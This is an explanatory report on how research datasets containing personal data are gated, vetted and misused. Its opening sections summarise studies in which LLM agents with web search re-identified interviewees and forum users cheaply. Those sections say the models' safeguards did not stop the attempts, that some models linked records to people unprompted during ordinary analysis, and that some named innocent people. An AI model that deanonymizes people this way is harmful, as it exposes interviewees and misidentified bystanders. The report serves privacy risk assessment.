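In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews on Hugging Face. An AI interviewer had asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested whether the scientists could be re-identified from their interviews. A language model selected the 24 interviews in which someone seemed to describe published work. Another model, with web search, then looked for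 the publications and rated its confidence in each match. Li checked the seven strongest matches by hand and accepted six.

Some of the six matches were theses, which have only one author and so identify the speaker. The others were papers with several authors, which narrow the possibilities to a few people. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes, and the models' safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Li got similar results by typing requests into ordinary chatbots with web search, so the intruder in the British test could use the method too.

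Li's six matches cover a quarter of the interviews Li tried to match but only about 5 per cent of the scientists. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the identities, so the matches rest on Li's judgement that many unusual details agreed. Scientists who describe their own publications are also easier to find than most people. However, the seventh speaker's project still seemed to be under review, and Li expects that person to become easier to identify when the paper comes out.

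Li told Anthropic about the matches one day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity, and that it regarded the redaction as a courtesy rather than a safeguard. It clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. Consent matters ethically, but as Xafis and Labude point out, it does not protect against re-identification. It lets people decide whether to accept the risk, and for that they need to know how large the risk is. The script for one group of interviews had assured participants that nothing they said would be attributed to them personally. Some of the scientists criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might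 not allow.

#### Tests with known answers

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran a different system on 33 of the same scientists' interviews. It named 11 people. After checking these matches by hand, the researchers accepted nine and rejected two that the transcripts contradicted. Like Li, they had difficulty confirming the answers, so they also built tests in which they knew everyone's identity.

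Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked a model with web search to identify the users. It correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times, for one to four dollars per profile. These users had chosen to be identifiable, so they had probably written more openly than someone who wanted to hide. The researchers acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

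In their larger tests, they matched LinkedIn profiles against a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts without using web search. When they set the system to guess only if it was very confident, so that 99 per cent of its guesses were right, it found the correct account for 45 per cent of people. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on film ratings published by Netflix, found the correct account for 0.1 per cent.

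The system's success rate fell only modestly as the number of candidates grew. At a looser setting, where 90 per cent of its guesses were right, it identified 68 per cent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000. The amount that people had written mattered much more. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, each user's profile was split in two. The system matched 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both halves, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A long chat history may therefore be much riskier than a single conversation, even if neither contains a name.

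In *AgentDoxx* (October 2026), Wen and Li extended the work to all 1,250 Anthropic interviews. They repeated the runs to weed out chance matches and found consistent candidates for 43 people, or 3.4 per cent, but again had no way to confirm them. They then used a language model to write 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best five of the 15 model set-ups they tried identified 47 to 48 per cent of these people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can run without a provider's safeguards. Success varied greatly by profession. On average, the set-ups confidently and correctly matched 51 per cent of professors but only 6 per cent of actors, who share their film credits with whole casts.

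The two figures, 3.4 and 48 per cent, differ mainly because of who was in the data. Everyone in the artificial set had a public profile and had chosen to describe it, and Wen and Li warn against applying the 48 per cent rate to the general population. The real interviews are a better guide to the risk in an ordinary release, though 3.4 per cent may be an underestimate because the method used on them relied on smaller models and counted only matches that kept recurring.

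Removing names gave little protection. Wen and Li used standard software to mask the names in 143 artificial interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. The best model still identified the subject in 85 per cent of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75 to 34 per cent, but it also made the interviews less accurate and so unsuitable for much research. Some models flagged the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

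### What cheap searching does to the formula

The Anthropic interviews support setting the probability of a re-identification attempt at 1 for public releases. Li tried within a day, Lermen and colleagues had also tried by February 2026, and Li tried again, with Wen, in October. All of them withheld the names, so their attempts resembled the publicity attacks anticipated in the Ontario guidelines. It is not known whether anyone with worse intentions also tried.

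Under the Ontario method, contracted recipients get a lower probability of attempting re-identification if they lack technical skill or money. This grade for capacity now means less for free text, because a chatbot subscription makes up for the lack of either. The publisher therefore has to rely on the recipient's motives and on the contract. With medium controls, the probability of an attempt rises from 0.2 at the lowest grade for motives and capacity to 0.4 at the highest.

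Recipients may also identify someone unintentionally through the tools they use. Wen and Li cite a study by Ko and colleagues in which models linked records to people during ordinary analysis that nobody had described as re-identification. In Wen and Li's own tests, an instruction to protect privacy cut the rate of correct identifications to 22 per cent on average, but the person's name still appeared in the search results in 44 per cent of runs. A researcher who lets an agent with web search summarise interviews may end up with names in a log file. A controlled platform without an internet connection would prevent the agent from searching, but some models could still name people from memory. Three of them identified 15 to 28 per cent of the artificial interviews without searching.

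A dataset that passes a motivated-intruder test may not pass it for long. On the 143 interviews, a small model from April 2025 identified 42 per cent of people and a larger one from July 2026 identified 95 per cent. The comparison is unfair because the models differ in size, but both were ordinary commercial products at the time. According to BLG, the 2025 guidelines suggest reassessing the risk every two or three years. That may be too slow for free text, and if a reassessment finds a higher risk after a release for anonymous download, the publisher cannot change the copies people already have. Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers find out what language models can do with a dataset before releasing it irreversibly. Wen and Li have kept their own artificial interviews private and plan to let others run tests through a controlled service.

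### How much weight the numbers can bear

The attempt probabilities are judgements. El Emam's *Evaluating Dimensions of Risk* offers a checklist for grading a recipient's motives and capacity, and the Ontario table turns such grades into figures like 0.4. A checklist makes two assessors more likely to agree, but it can't show that four in ten such recipients would try to re-identify someone. Most attempts would be secret, so there is little to check the figures against. Small errors can matter. In the example with groups of five, the release passes at 0.4 but fails at 0.5, the next value in the table.

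Palisson calls this kind of scoring arbitrary and argues that multiplying the two probabilities makes no sense, because a weakly protected dataset is more likely to attract an attack. Multiplication is the correct way to calculate the chance of two events when the second depends on the first. But the objection applies to the table, which gives the same probability of an attempt whether the data is easy or hard to re-identify. Palisson also complains that the formula ignores the damage done, which is only partly right because the damage determines the threshold.

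He also considers it a serious conceptual error to treat an attack on public data as certain. That assumption is surely wrong as a forecast for many datasets that nobody cares about, but it is easier to defend as a planning rule, because a publisher who assumes a probability of 0.5 and turns out to be wrong cannot take the data back. The drawback is that people get coarser data than they might safely have had.

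The formula is least useful for the material that makes up most AI training sets. The Ontario guidelines cover tabular data, so applying them to scraped images is an extrapolation. When a clear photograph of a face has the person's name in the caption, as some in CommonPool do, an attempt to identify the person is nearly certain to succeed. The risk is then about equal to the probability of an attempt, and only the lowest score in the Ontario table, 0.05, would meet the 9 per cent threshold. Even then, the minimum group size would rule out the release. Vetting can reduce the number of people who see such pictures, but it doesn't compensate for leaving the names in.

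The formula counts only correct matches, but wrong matches also do harm. Wen and Li found that when the right name appeared in a model's search results but the model gave another answer, it named a specific innocent person in 82 per cent of cases. That person could then face questions about remarks they never made. De-identifying data more heavily may increase this risk if it leaves an intruder with enough detail to guess but too little to guess correctly.

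The formula also leaves out harmful uses that don't require re-identification. IPC Ontario warns that de-identified data can still support stigmatising conclusions about groups, and recommends an ethics review as an extra precaution. If a company wants to clone donated voices, the probability that it will attempt re-identification could be close to zero. A committee that refused it access would hardly change the calculated risk, even though the refusal would keep the recordings from a company that planned to misuse them.

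## Registration: accounts, forms and accepted terms

Registration does little to lower the risk that the Ontario method calculates, but it lets the publisher write to the people who hold the data.

### A gated dataset on Hugging Face

*Cephalonauts One* (2026) describes a gated Hugging Face dataset of brain scans for research on decoding speech. To open the files, users must accept terms that forbid them to identify or contact the volunteers. Users must also follow their institution's ethics rules and share the data only under the same conditions.

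Datasets on Hugging Face are ungated by default. According to *Gated datasets*, a publisher can turn on access requests in the settings, and approval is automatic unless the publisher chooses otherwise. The basic form shares the user's username and email address with the publisher, who can add text boxes, tick boxes, dates, a list of countries and drop-down menus. Hugging Face's sample form asks for a company, a country and an intended use, and includes a tick box for promising non-commercial use. Under automatic approval, nobody reads the answers before the user gets access, so a user can enter an invented company and still get the files.

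Under manual approval, requests wait in a list until the publisher accepts or rejects them. The publisher can also admit people who never applied. Publishers decide how strict to be, and may look up every applicant or approve everyone without checking. Some check applicants elsewhere and use software to send their decisions to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the matching guide for AI models, gives the example of Llama 2, a language model for which Meta at first took requests on its own website.

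The user has to log in, open the dataset's page in a browser and click to agree. A script can then download the files if it supplies a token, a kind of password tied to the account. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so five members of a laboratory need five approvals. This gives the publisher a more detailed list than one signature from a university would. But when a researcher changes jobs, the email address on the list may stop working while the files stay on the laboratory's server.

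The publisher can revoke access without notice, even from users whom the software approved automatically. A rejected user cannot request access again from the same account, but can open another account with a second email address.

On Hugging Face, a publisher whose licence forbids distribution in the European Union can block EU users, but only if the dataset is already gated. Hugging Face determines location by IP address, so someone in Paris could get around the block with a VPN, and an American visiting Paris would be unable to open the files. Blocking EU users doesn't make a dataset comply with European privacy law.

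### Registered access in genomics

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international coalition that promotes the sharing of genetic data, uses the term "registered access" for something stricter than ordinary registration. In *Registered access*, Dyke, Linden and colleagues (2018) propose checking a person's professional role once and then giving that person access to many datasets, without a committee reviewing each research project. This is a light form of vetted access, because someone confirms the applicant's role.

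The process has three stages. In the first, authentication, applicants prove who they are. A researcher would normally log in with a university account, and the university would confirm that the person works there as a researcher. A researcher confirmed this way can vouch for another, such as a student with no publications, and other registered users can see who vouched for whom. Doctors can give a licence number instead.

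In the second stage, attestation, the applicant agrees to seven statements about using the data. One forbids attempts to identify people unless the institution responsible for the data gives written permission. Dyke and colleagues included that exception partly to allow research into privacy risks, so it could cover an audit like the one of CommonPool.

The last step is authorization. The registry confirms the person's status to the organisation that holds the data, so the organisation can grant the access that role allows without checking the person itself.

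GA4GH explored the model in three projects. Beacon lets researchers check whether databases around the world contain a particular genetic variant, and registered users would also learn, for example, whether the people who carry it have a certain disease. Matchmaker Exchange connects investigators who have patients with similar rare disorders. Registration would let one investigator see details of a matching case without having to submit a patient's details too. The BRCA Challenge collects evidence about variants in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, and registered users would see patient data that it cannot publish openly. Separately, ELIXIR, a European network for biological data, piloted the login through a researcher's own institution.

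These pilots settled how people should register but did not test whether registered users behave better than anonymous ones. They also showed that it is hard to confirm even that someone is a researcher. The planners doubted that publications prove current research activity, partly because some journals accept almost any paper. A university address often doesn't distinguish researchers from students and office staff. The planners often found it harder to decide which institutions to trust than to check individuals, and the institutions would also have to report promptly when someone left. Journalists and members of the public, who fit neither of the first two categories (researchers and clinicians), would have to ask a committee for an individual decision.

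### What a completed form proves

An automatic gate involves none of this checking. It shows that somebody controlled a working account, agreed to the terms at a recorded time and left an email address. Hugging Face also gives the publisher a full name, but this is only the name on the user's profile. The form doesn't show who the person is, whether they can keep the data safe or whether they told the truth about their purpose. In the case of *Cephalonauts One*, a click records a promise to follow ethics rules, but the researcher may never have contacted an ethics board. Dyke and colleagues warn that self-reported details provide little accountability and make identity theft possible. Someone could register as a real neuroscientist and leave that person to answer for any misuse of the data.

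Registration can still influence people who mean to behave well. *Harm or Humor* (2026), which tests whether AI models recognise harmful jokes, uses some images from a dataset whose owners share it only under an access agreement. The team published its own labels for those images but not the images, and told readers to apply to the owners for them. That is how such terms should work, but the team members were named on the paper and had a reputation to protect. Someone planning to clone voices can register with a throwaway email address, so registration deters careless users more than determined ones.

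The contact list is probably the most useful thing a publisher gets from registration. Hugging Face lets publishers download it as a file with each user's email address and the date of the request. *sharetrawl* is a gated collection of 244,484 chatbot conversations that people had shared publicly. Its terms, like BabelFake's agreement, make use of the contact list by requiring users to delete any conversation that the maintainers tell them has been removed.

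### ImageNet and its copies

ImageNet is a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, some of which show people, that became a standard test for image recognition. To get the full collection, users must log in or request access and accept terms that limit them to non-commercial research and education. The sign-up form marks the username, password and email address as required, but not the person's name or organisation.

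The ImageNet form used to be stricter about email addresses. In an old forum thread, *Can not download IMAGENET images with free (non academic) email address*, a user quotes an error message refusing addresses from Gmail and similar services. Another user replies that they had used an alumni address from their business school. An alumni address is weak evidence that someone does research now, since it only shows that they once studied at the school.

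Users can also get the most popular part of ImageNet, about 1.3 million training images, in several other ways. ImageNet directs them to Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. On Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, users share their contact details and accept nearly the same terms, which still contain a placeholder where the researcher's name should go. A notice sent to ImageNet's account holders would miss people who registered only on Kaggle.

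Some people use ImageNet without registering. The terms let a researcher share the images with colleagues who first agree to the same conditions. Instructions from Hyak, a computing cluster at the University of Washington, have its staff register once and then tell the cluster's users that by accessing the data they agree to the terms. This may well be within the rules, but ImageNet's maintainers receive only one name and do not know how many people use the files. On the file-sharing site Academic Torrents, *ImageNet LSVRC 2012 Training Set (Object Detection)*, a listing that credits Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, offers 148 gigabytes of training images. Its description includes the terms, but people who download the images there are not added to ImageNet's contact list. On Hugging Face, which also hosts the gated version, a separate upload by mlx-vision, *imagenet-1k*, listed the validation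 images with no access notice.

### WildChat's looser conditions

WildChat is a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, gathered them by offering free use of the chatbots to people who agreed to share what they typed. According to Ai2, these people did not need to create an account or give any personal information. That protected them at the time, but it also means Ai2 has no contact details to warn them if something they typed turns out to identify them.

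Ai2 first released WildChat under its own ImpACT licence. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) records that the later public version, WildChat-4.8M, has an ODC-By licence, which allows almost any use as long as the source is credited. When Ai2 (2024) made the same change for Dolma, a large text collection, it said researchers were using the data in unexpected ways that needed a more flexible licence. Ai2 may have changed WildChat's licence for the same reason.

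Ai2 kept access restrictions on the version of WildChat that includes toxic conversations. *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* asks applicants to justify in detail their need for toxic material, and warns that "for research purposes" is too vague. *WildChat 4.8M bucket*, a copy of the card for the public version, adds that approval is manual and recommends the non-toxic version for most purposes.

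The stricter condition depends on how offensive a conversation is, which has little to do with how much it reveals about the person typing. A polite request for help with a résumé can include the user's whole work history and so reveal more than an insult, which may identify nobody. Ai2 tries to remove personal details from the data and now also searches for working passwords and access keys. But *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that sensitive information remained after the first automatic cleaning. Other researchers found it and told WildChat's creators, who then removed more.

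People who had already downloaded the data still had the earlier text, and some had got it from somewhere other than Ai2. UMass Unity's *Wildchat*, a catalogue entry for a university computing cluster, shows that the cluster copied the data from another user's upload in July 2024. Even a complete list of the people who used Ai2's page would have left out this cluster and everyone who used its copy.

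### Common Voice moves to its own platform

In October 2025 the Mozilla Foundation made Mozilla Data Collective the only official source of Common Voice recordings, so developers now need an account there and must accept new terms. Common Voice previously controlled access through Hugging Face, and a forum reply in *How to customize the "User Access requests" message?* recommends the wording of its access request there as a template.

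Mozilla's reasons went beyond privacy. Communities that had donated speech began to ask who profited from it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026). Some still wanted fully open licences, while others wanted more control or payment. Mozilla's new platform lets each group set its own conditions.

Mozilla Data Collective tells data owners that the people who access their datasets are "authenticated". For most users this can't mean much more than having a working account. Its sign-up page asks people to use an organisation's email address "if you have one". The terms require truthful details, and the platform may ask for further documents for certain datasets. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025) also lists technical protections such as watermarks, deliberate delays and marks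 specific to each user, but doesn't specify which datasets have them.

In May 2026 the Mozilla Foundation (2026) introduced a setting that lets dataset owners withhold their data until they have approved each request. By then the platform had more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations, so the amount of checking is likely to vary considerably between owners.

When the platform closes an account, the user must delete downloaded data only as far as the dataset's own licence requires. Mozilla has emptied at least one of its old Hugging Face pages, *common voice 13 0*. The page still showed 2,066 downloads in the previous month, probably because old scripts keep requesting the files.

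### How many datasets are gated, and how many requests fail?

No published figures seem to exist for how many of the 1.5 million datasets on Hugging Face are gated, how many requests publishers refuse, or how often ungated copies of gated datasets appear. Hugging Face could calculate the first two from its own records. Outsiders could estimate how many datasets are gated by checking a random sample of pages. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes this kind of check for AI models, in which people recorded whether each model was gated and what the form asked for.

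The nearest measurement for datasets comes from education research. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) selected 172 datasets, of which 130 were available by direct download, 24 after logging in and 18 on request. It left out another 17 whose owners had offered them on request but did not supply them. With those included, about 69 per cent were available by direct download and 13 per cent after a login, while 19 per cent were offered on request. Practice differs between fields. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) examined 13 collections of requests for malicious code and found that none restricted access at first release. Those collections are dangerous for reasons other than privacy, so they are weak evidence about access to personal data.

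Of the 17 datasets missing from the education review, 12 were missing because the owner never replied, and only three because the owner declined. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) reports a similar pattern in research on lying. Its compilers emailed 82 authors about 88 datasets, sent reminders, and received three datasets. Four of the authors who replied no longer had the data, and three could not share it because of restrictions.

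Those requests were made by email rather than through a gate, but manual approval has the same weakness. If the only person who reads the requests leaves the field, access ends even though nobody decided to end it. Automatic approval keeps working, which is an advantage for research even though it checks nothing.

Peng and colleagues counted stray copies of a few well-known face datasets. Nobody appears to have counted them for a representative sample of gated datasets.

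### What registrants give up

Registration creates a second collection of personal information, about the datasets' users. Anyone who publishes a gated dataset on Hugging Face receives the email addresses of the people who request access. Mozilla Data Collective collects users' names, email addresses, organisations, approximate locations and a record of what they view on the site. It shares some information with an analytics company, and dataset owners may also ask for a name and affiliation. Mozilla Data Collective promises to keep the information no longer than necessary but sets no fixed date for deleting it.

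For most users, registration is a small burden, comparable to signing up for a newsletter. The burden is greater for someone whose interest in the data is itself sensitive. An auditor who registers alerts the publisher to a possible audit, and the publisher can then cut off access without giving a reason. A researcher who must explain in detail why they need toxic conversations may have to reveal an unpublished idea to a competitor.

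To reduce the exposure, Dyke and colleagues suggest that the registry keep the researcher's name and send the data's host only a code and confirmation of their status. The host could still block that code and ask the registry to forward a warning.

Deciding how long to keep the list of registrants is harder. Deleting old entries protects the people on it, but copies of a dataset can last for decades. Once the publisher has deleted a user's address, it can no longer tell them that a speaker or patient wants to be removed from the data.

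## Vetting: deciding who is a qualified researcher and what is a permitted purpose

An automatic form accepts whatever the applicant enters without checking it. A reviewer has to judge whether applicants are who they claim to be, whether they are qualified to handle the data, and whether their purpose is allowed. These need separate checks, because an applicant can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a surgeon with a genuine hospital post may want records for a study that the patients never agreed to, and a student with an excellent project may have nowhere safe to store them.

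Many repositories use the phrase "bona fide researcher" to cover both identity and qualification. It means a person whom others accept as doing real research. Applicants usually show this with a position at an institution, publications or a sponsor. How much a position proves depends on who confirms it. *Common ELIXIR Service for Researcher Authentication and Authorisation* (Linden, Prochazka and colleagues, 2018) describes a login system that sorts people into three classes. A university has to confirm that someone is "faculty" (a researcher or teacher) or a "member" (which includes other staff and students), but a person can become an "affiliate" just by showing that they control an email address at the organisation.

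### PhysioNet checks the person

PhysioNet's hospital records are a common source of training data for medical AI. MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25* gives the example of PULSE-HF, a model that uses an electrocardiogram to predict how a patient with heart failure will fare over the next year.

To get the MIMIC records, a researcher first opens a PhysioNet account and takes an online course on research with human subjects. MIMIC advises applicants to upload the full completion report, because a certificate alone can lead to rejection. Applicants also state where they work. Students and postdoctoral researchers must name a supervisor or head of department who can confirm their affiliation, and may not name themselves or a fellow student. An institutional email address helps but is not compulsory. PhysioNet's staff then approve or reject the applicant. An approved researcher must sign a separate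 agreement for each dataset, so someone who wants the X-rays, the doctors' notes and the emergency department records signs three.

The check on purpose is much lighter. Users promise to use the data only for lawful scientific research and to state a "general purpose" in their application. None of the ten promises in PhysioNet's agreement requires them to report back on what they did. Users who publish results must also publish their code, which lets outsiders see how they used the records, but this requirement doesn't apply to users who publish nothing.

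This arrangement suits machine learning, since a researcher who trains a model on hospital records often can't predict what the model will be useful for. It also means PhysioNet would have trouble noticing if a user's purpose changed.

### dbGaP checks the project

The Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which belongs to the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), holds genetic data together with information about people's health and traits. Applicants must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists whose institutions authorise the request, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026).

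*Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ*, a November 2025 ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes NIH's procedure for granting access to data. The lead researcher describes the project in a data access request. A contract attached to the request binds the researcher, the institution and NIH. An NIH committee then checks that the project fits the participants' consent and any other restrictions on the data. If participants agreed only to heart disease research, for example, the committee should refuse a study of schizophrenia.

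Approved researchers may use the data only for the project described in their access request. They may not share it with anyone the request doesn't cover, and they must report their results and publications every year. Since January 2025, they must also attest that the computers holding the data meet the federal security standard NIST SP 800-171, according to COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025).

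NIH approves each project separately, so a scientist with a new question has to apply again even if the files are already on the laboratory's computer. PhysioNet doesn't require this. The stricter rule gives NIH a written purpose to compare with the eventual paper.

### The European Union's vetted researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give data to "vetted researchers" who study systemic risks in the EU. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that an independent authority in each member state assesses applications and acts as intermediary with the platforms. Researchers therefore don't need permission from the company they are studying.

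Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, be able to keep the data secure and confidential, and ask only for data that the research needs. European Commission (2025) guidance lists all but the first of these conditions for a simpler route too, which covers data that is already public. The simpler route is also open to researchers at non-profit bodies and associations, according to *Researchers’ access to data* by ANCOM, the Romanian regulator. The requirement to be independent of commercial interests would exclude a company that wanted to train a product on users' posts, however good its security.

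Applicants fill in a form on an EU portal. Platforms publish catalogues of the data they hold, but under the European Commission's procedural rules a researcher may also ask for data that isn't listed. The platform suggests how to provide access, and the regulator in the country where the platform is established decides.

The portal opened on 28 October 2025, and regulators began assessing applications the next day, according to Medienrat (2025), a Belgian media regulator. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe a request their team filed with the Dutch regulator on the opening day. The refusal came in February 2026 from Ireland, where TikTok is based. Two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, and their security plans followed standards they had used in successful grant applications. Even experienced academics can therefore be refused,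 though one case isn't enough to judge how strict the regulators are.

In May 2026, the European Commission and several regulators met the platforms to help launch the first data requests from vetted researchers (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The system was then nearly seven months old, so there is still little evidence about how well it works.

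| | PhysioNet (MIMIC) | dbGaP | EU vetted researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Staff check; students and postdocs need a referee | The institution vouches for its employee | Regulator assesses the application |
| Qualification | Training course, stated affiliation | Senior post, institution's authorisation | Research organisation, no commercial interests, disclosed funding, data security |
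| Purpose | Lawful scientific research, described in general terms | A specific project that fits participants' consent | Research on systemic risks, using only necessary data |
| Who decides | PhysioNet staff | NIH committee | National regulator |

### How GA4GH Passports carry decisions between repositories

A researcher who combines data from several archives may have to prove their employment to each one. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes a technical standard that lets archives reuse each other's checks. A Passport is a set of digital statements, called visas, about one person. Each visa comes from an organisation able to vouch for its contents.

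There are five types of visa:

- A university can confirm that someone is a researcher.
- It can also state the person's role there, such as faculty member.
- Another visa records that the person has accepted particular terms.
- A data access committee can issue one that grants access to a dataset.
- The last type confirms that two accounts belong to the same person, which matters when the committee knows a researcher by one username and the computing platform by another.

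Suppose a committee approves a geneticist's application. It records the decision, and when she next logs in, software called a broker collects her visas into a Passport. She then asks a computing platform to open the dataset. The platform checks the digital signature on each visa for tampering and gives her access. She doesn't have to send the platform her application or CV. Both dbGaP and its European counterpart, the European Genome-Phenome Archive, support the standard.

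Visas expire, and an issuer can revoke one early, for instance when the researcher changes jobs. How quickly the issuer does this depends on the institution. In Linden and colleagues' system, users confirm their affiliation every 12 months, so a former employee could keep the status for most of a year if the university doesn't report the departure.

The standard saves repeated paperwork but does not improve the original decision. If a committee approves a misleading application, the visa will carry that approval to other platforms just as it would for an honest application. None of the five visa types records that someone is under investigation. That information would have mattered in the best-documented case of a researcher who deceived a data access committee.

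### How race researchers obtained the ABCD data

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 11,000 American children since 2015, collecting brain scans, test results and DNA. In January 2026, McIntire reported that a group of people who were not eligible to access the data had used it to argue that some races are innately more intelligent than others. They got the data through Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor at Cleveland State University.

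The group had begun with a similar study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. In March 2018 John Fuerst, a graduate student in the group, emailed Pesta that a proposal about sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data for research on race and intelligence. Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish blogger, suggested disguising other applications with ordinary medical terms. McIntire found these messages in the records of a lawsuit that Pesta later brought against the university.

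Pesta sent NIH three requests for the Philadelphia data that year, and NIH approved all of them. In April he proposed to study differences in cognitive ability between the sexes, and in July whether ancestry predicts mental illness. In September he proposed to study how well polygenic scores work in different ethnic groups. These scores add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait.

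Eight days before the September request, Pesta had asked his university for a paid sabbatical to study why some people, "and groups of people", are smarter than others. The Sixth Circuit observed that he described the research clearly in the sabbatical request, unlike in his requests to NIH. The university approved the sabbatical without objection. It was also a party to the NIH contracts, so it had both descriptions of his plans, but there is no sign that anyone compared them.

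In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst, Kirkegaard and a fourth author published a paper on the Philadelphia children. They proposed genetics as a partial explanation for differences in average intelligence between groups. Other scientists criticised them for discounting non-genetic explanations. Their only measure of the families' social position was the parents' education. After outside researchers complained, NIH ordered Pesta in September to stop work on the data and explain himself.

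About a year later, while that investigation was still open, NIH approved his request for the ABCD data. McIntire asked the agency why and got no answer.

NIH announced in May 2021 that Pesta had done research that his July request didn't describe, uploaded genetic data to an unapproved server in the Netherlands, and failed to report the 2019 paper when he renewed his access. When he appealed, NIH added that Fuerst apparently had the data and refused to destroy it. NIH barred Pesta from its repositories for three years, its most severe penalty up to then, and Cleveland State fired him in 2022. Pesta denies misleading NIH and says his research was sound.

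Pesta had not yet published anything from the ABCD data when NIH suspended him, but Fuerst and others kept using it. McIntire counts at least 16 papers by the group and reports that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok have cited some of them in answers about race and intelligence. In their reply, *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth*, the ABCD Study's scientists object that Pesta published no articles with the data. That doesn't contradict McIntire, who attributed the papers to the group. They also confirm that Pesta gave misleading information to get the data and passed it to an unauthorised person, who then published material based on it.

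The records contained no names. The study's leaders gave this as one reason for not telling the families, and said they also wanted to spare them distress and avoid publicising the claims. Several families told McIntire that they should have heard about it from the study and would never have joined if they had known of such a use.

#### Would the new rules have stopped it?

The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* describes the stricter process that NIH has since introduced. Applicants must work at an accredited institution, take training in responsible use and have no record of misusing data. Users must also pass a knowledge test and keep the data on highly secure computers.

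Pesta could probably have met most of these conditions. He had a genuine university post, and nothing suggests that he would have failed a test on the rules. The ban on people with a record of misuse would not have stopped him, because NIH approved the ABCD request before it reached its findings. A freeze on new approvals during an investigation would have. But it would also penalise researchers over complaints that turn out to be wrong, so it would need a time limit. NIH took 20 months to reach a decision on Pesta.

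Better identity checks would have helped in a different case. In 2024 an unidentified researcher in China obtained the ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university. McIntire learned of this from a former NIH official and one of the study's directors. Having researchers log in through their university's own system, with a digital visa to confirm their role, is designed to prevent such fraud. It would not have stopped Pesta, whose identity and job were genuine.

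#### How often does this happen?

McIntire found at least 63 occasions since 2007 when someone improperly released NIH genomic data, used it for unapproved purposes or left it open to theft. NIH approved more than 92,000 requests over the same period, so there was about one known incident for every 1,500 approvals. Many were security failures that did not involve a false purpose.

However, the known incidents are a poor guide to deliberate deception. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US government's auditors, warns that NIH may be missing violations that researchers don't report. According to MeriTalk, a trade news site, NIH told the auditors that it reviews an institution's compliance once it has reason to believe something has gone wrong. Researchers who lied about their purpose are unlikely to report themselves. In Pesta's case, scientists who had read his paper raised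 the alarm. Kirkegaard had pointed out in an email that the group could also check its beliefs privately by running analyses it never published. NIH would have had no paper from those analyses to compare with the application.

### The UK Biobank allegations

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about half a million British volunteers. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported, based partly on undercover recordings, that a "race science" network that included Kirkegaard had obtained some of this data.

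UK Biobank denied it the same day. Its *A message to our participants* (2024) states that it had never approved any of the people named, and had blocked Kirkegaard's group because they were "not bona fide researchers". A search of the internet and the dark web had found no participants' records in the hands of unapproved people. UK Biobank's analysts read the part of the transcript the newspaper gave them, in which the speakers mentioned a type of file that UK Biobank doesn't use. They concluded that the group was most likely talking about summary data, which anyone can get.

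Summary data from a genetic study lists the variants the researchers examined and how strongly each was associated with a trait across all the volunteers. It contains no individual's record. Scientists publish this data so that others can check and reuse it, for example to build polygenic scores.

UK Biobank obviously stood to benefit from this explanation, and it had not seen the full recording. Its search also came before the 2026 listings offering UK Biobank data for sale. Still, the detail about the file type supports its account, and UK Biobank says that Kirkegaard had previously claimed to have the data while still trying to obtain it. The recorded boasts don't prove that the group had individual records.

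If UK Biobank is right, its vetting worked and the group continued its work with material that needed no application. A committee can refuse a purpose only when someone has to ask for the data. UK Biobank doesn't allow "race science" with its records, but it has no such control over people who download published statistics. Similarly, if the owner of a voice collection vets access to the recordings but releases a model trained on them for anonymous download, someone refused the recordings could still use the model.

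### Why repositories want an institution behind the applicant

A data use agreement is hard to enforce against an individual. A freelance researcher who breaks one may live abroad, have little money and have no employer the data provider can complain to. A university has a legal department, a reputation to protect and access to government data that it wants to keep. It can also interview its staff, inspect their computers and dismiss them.

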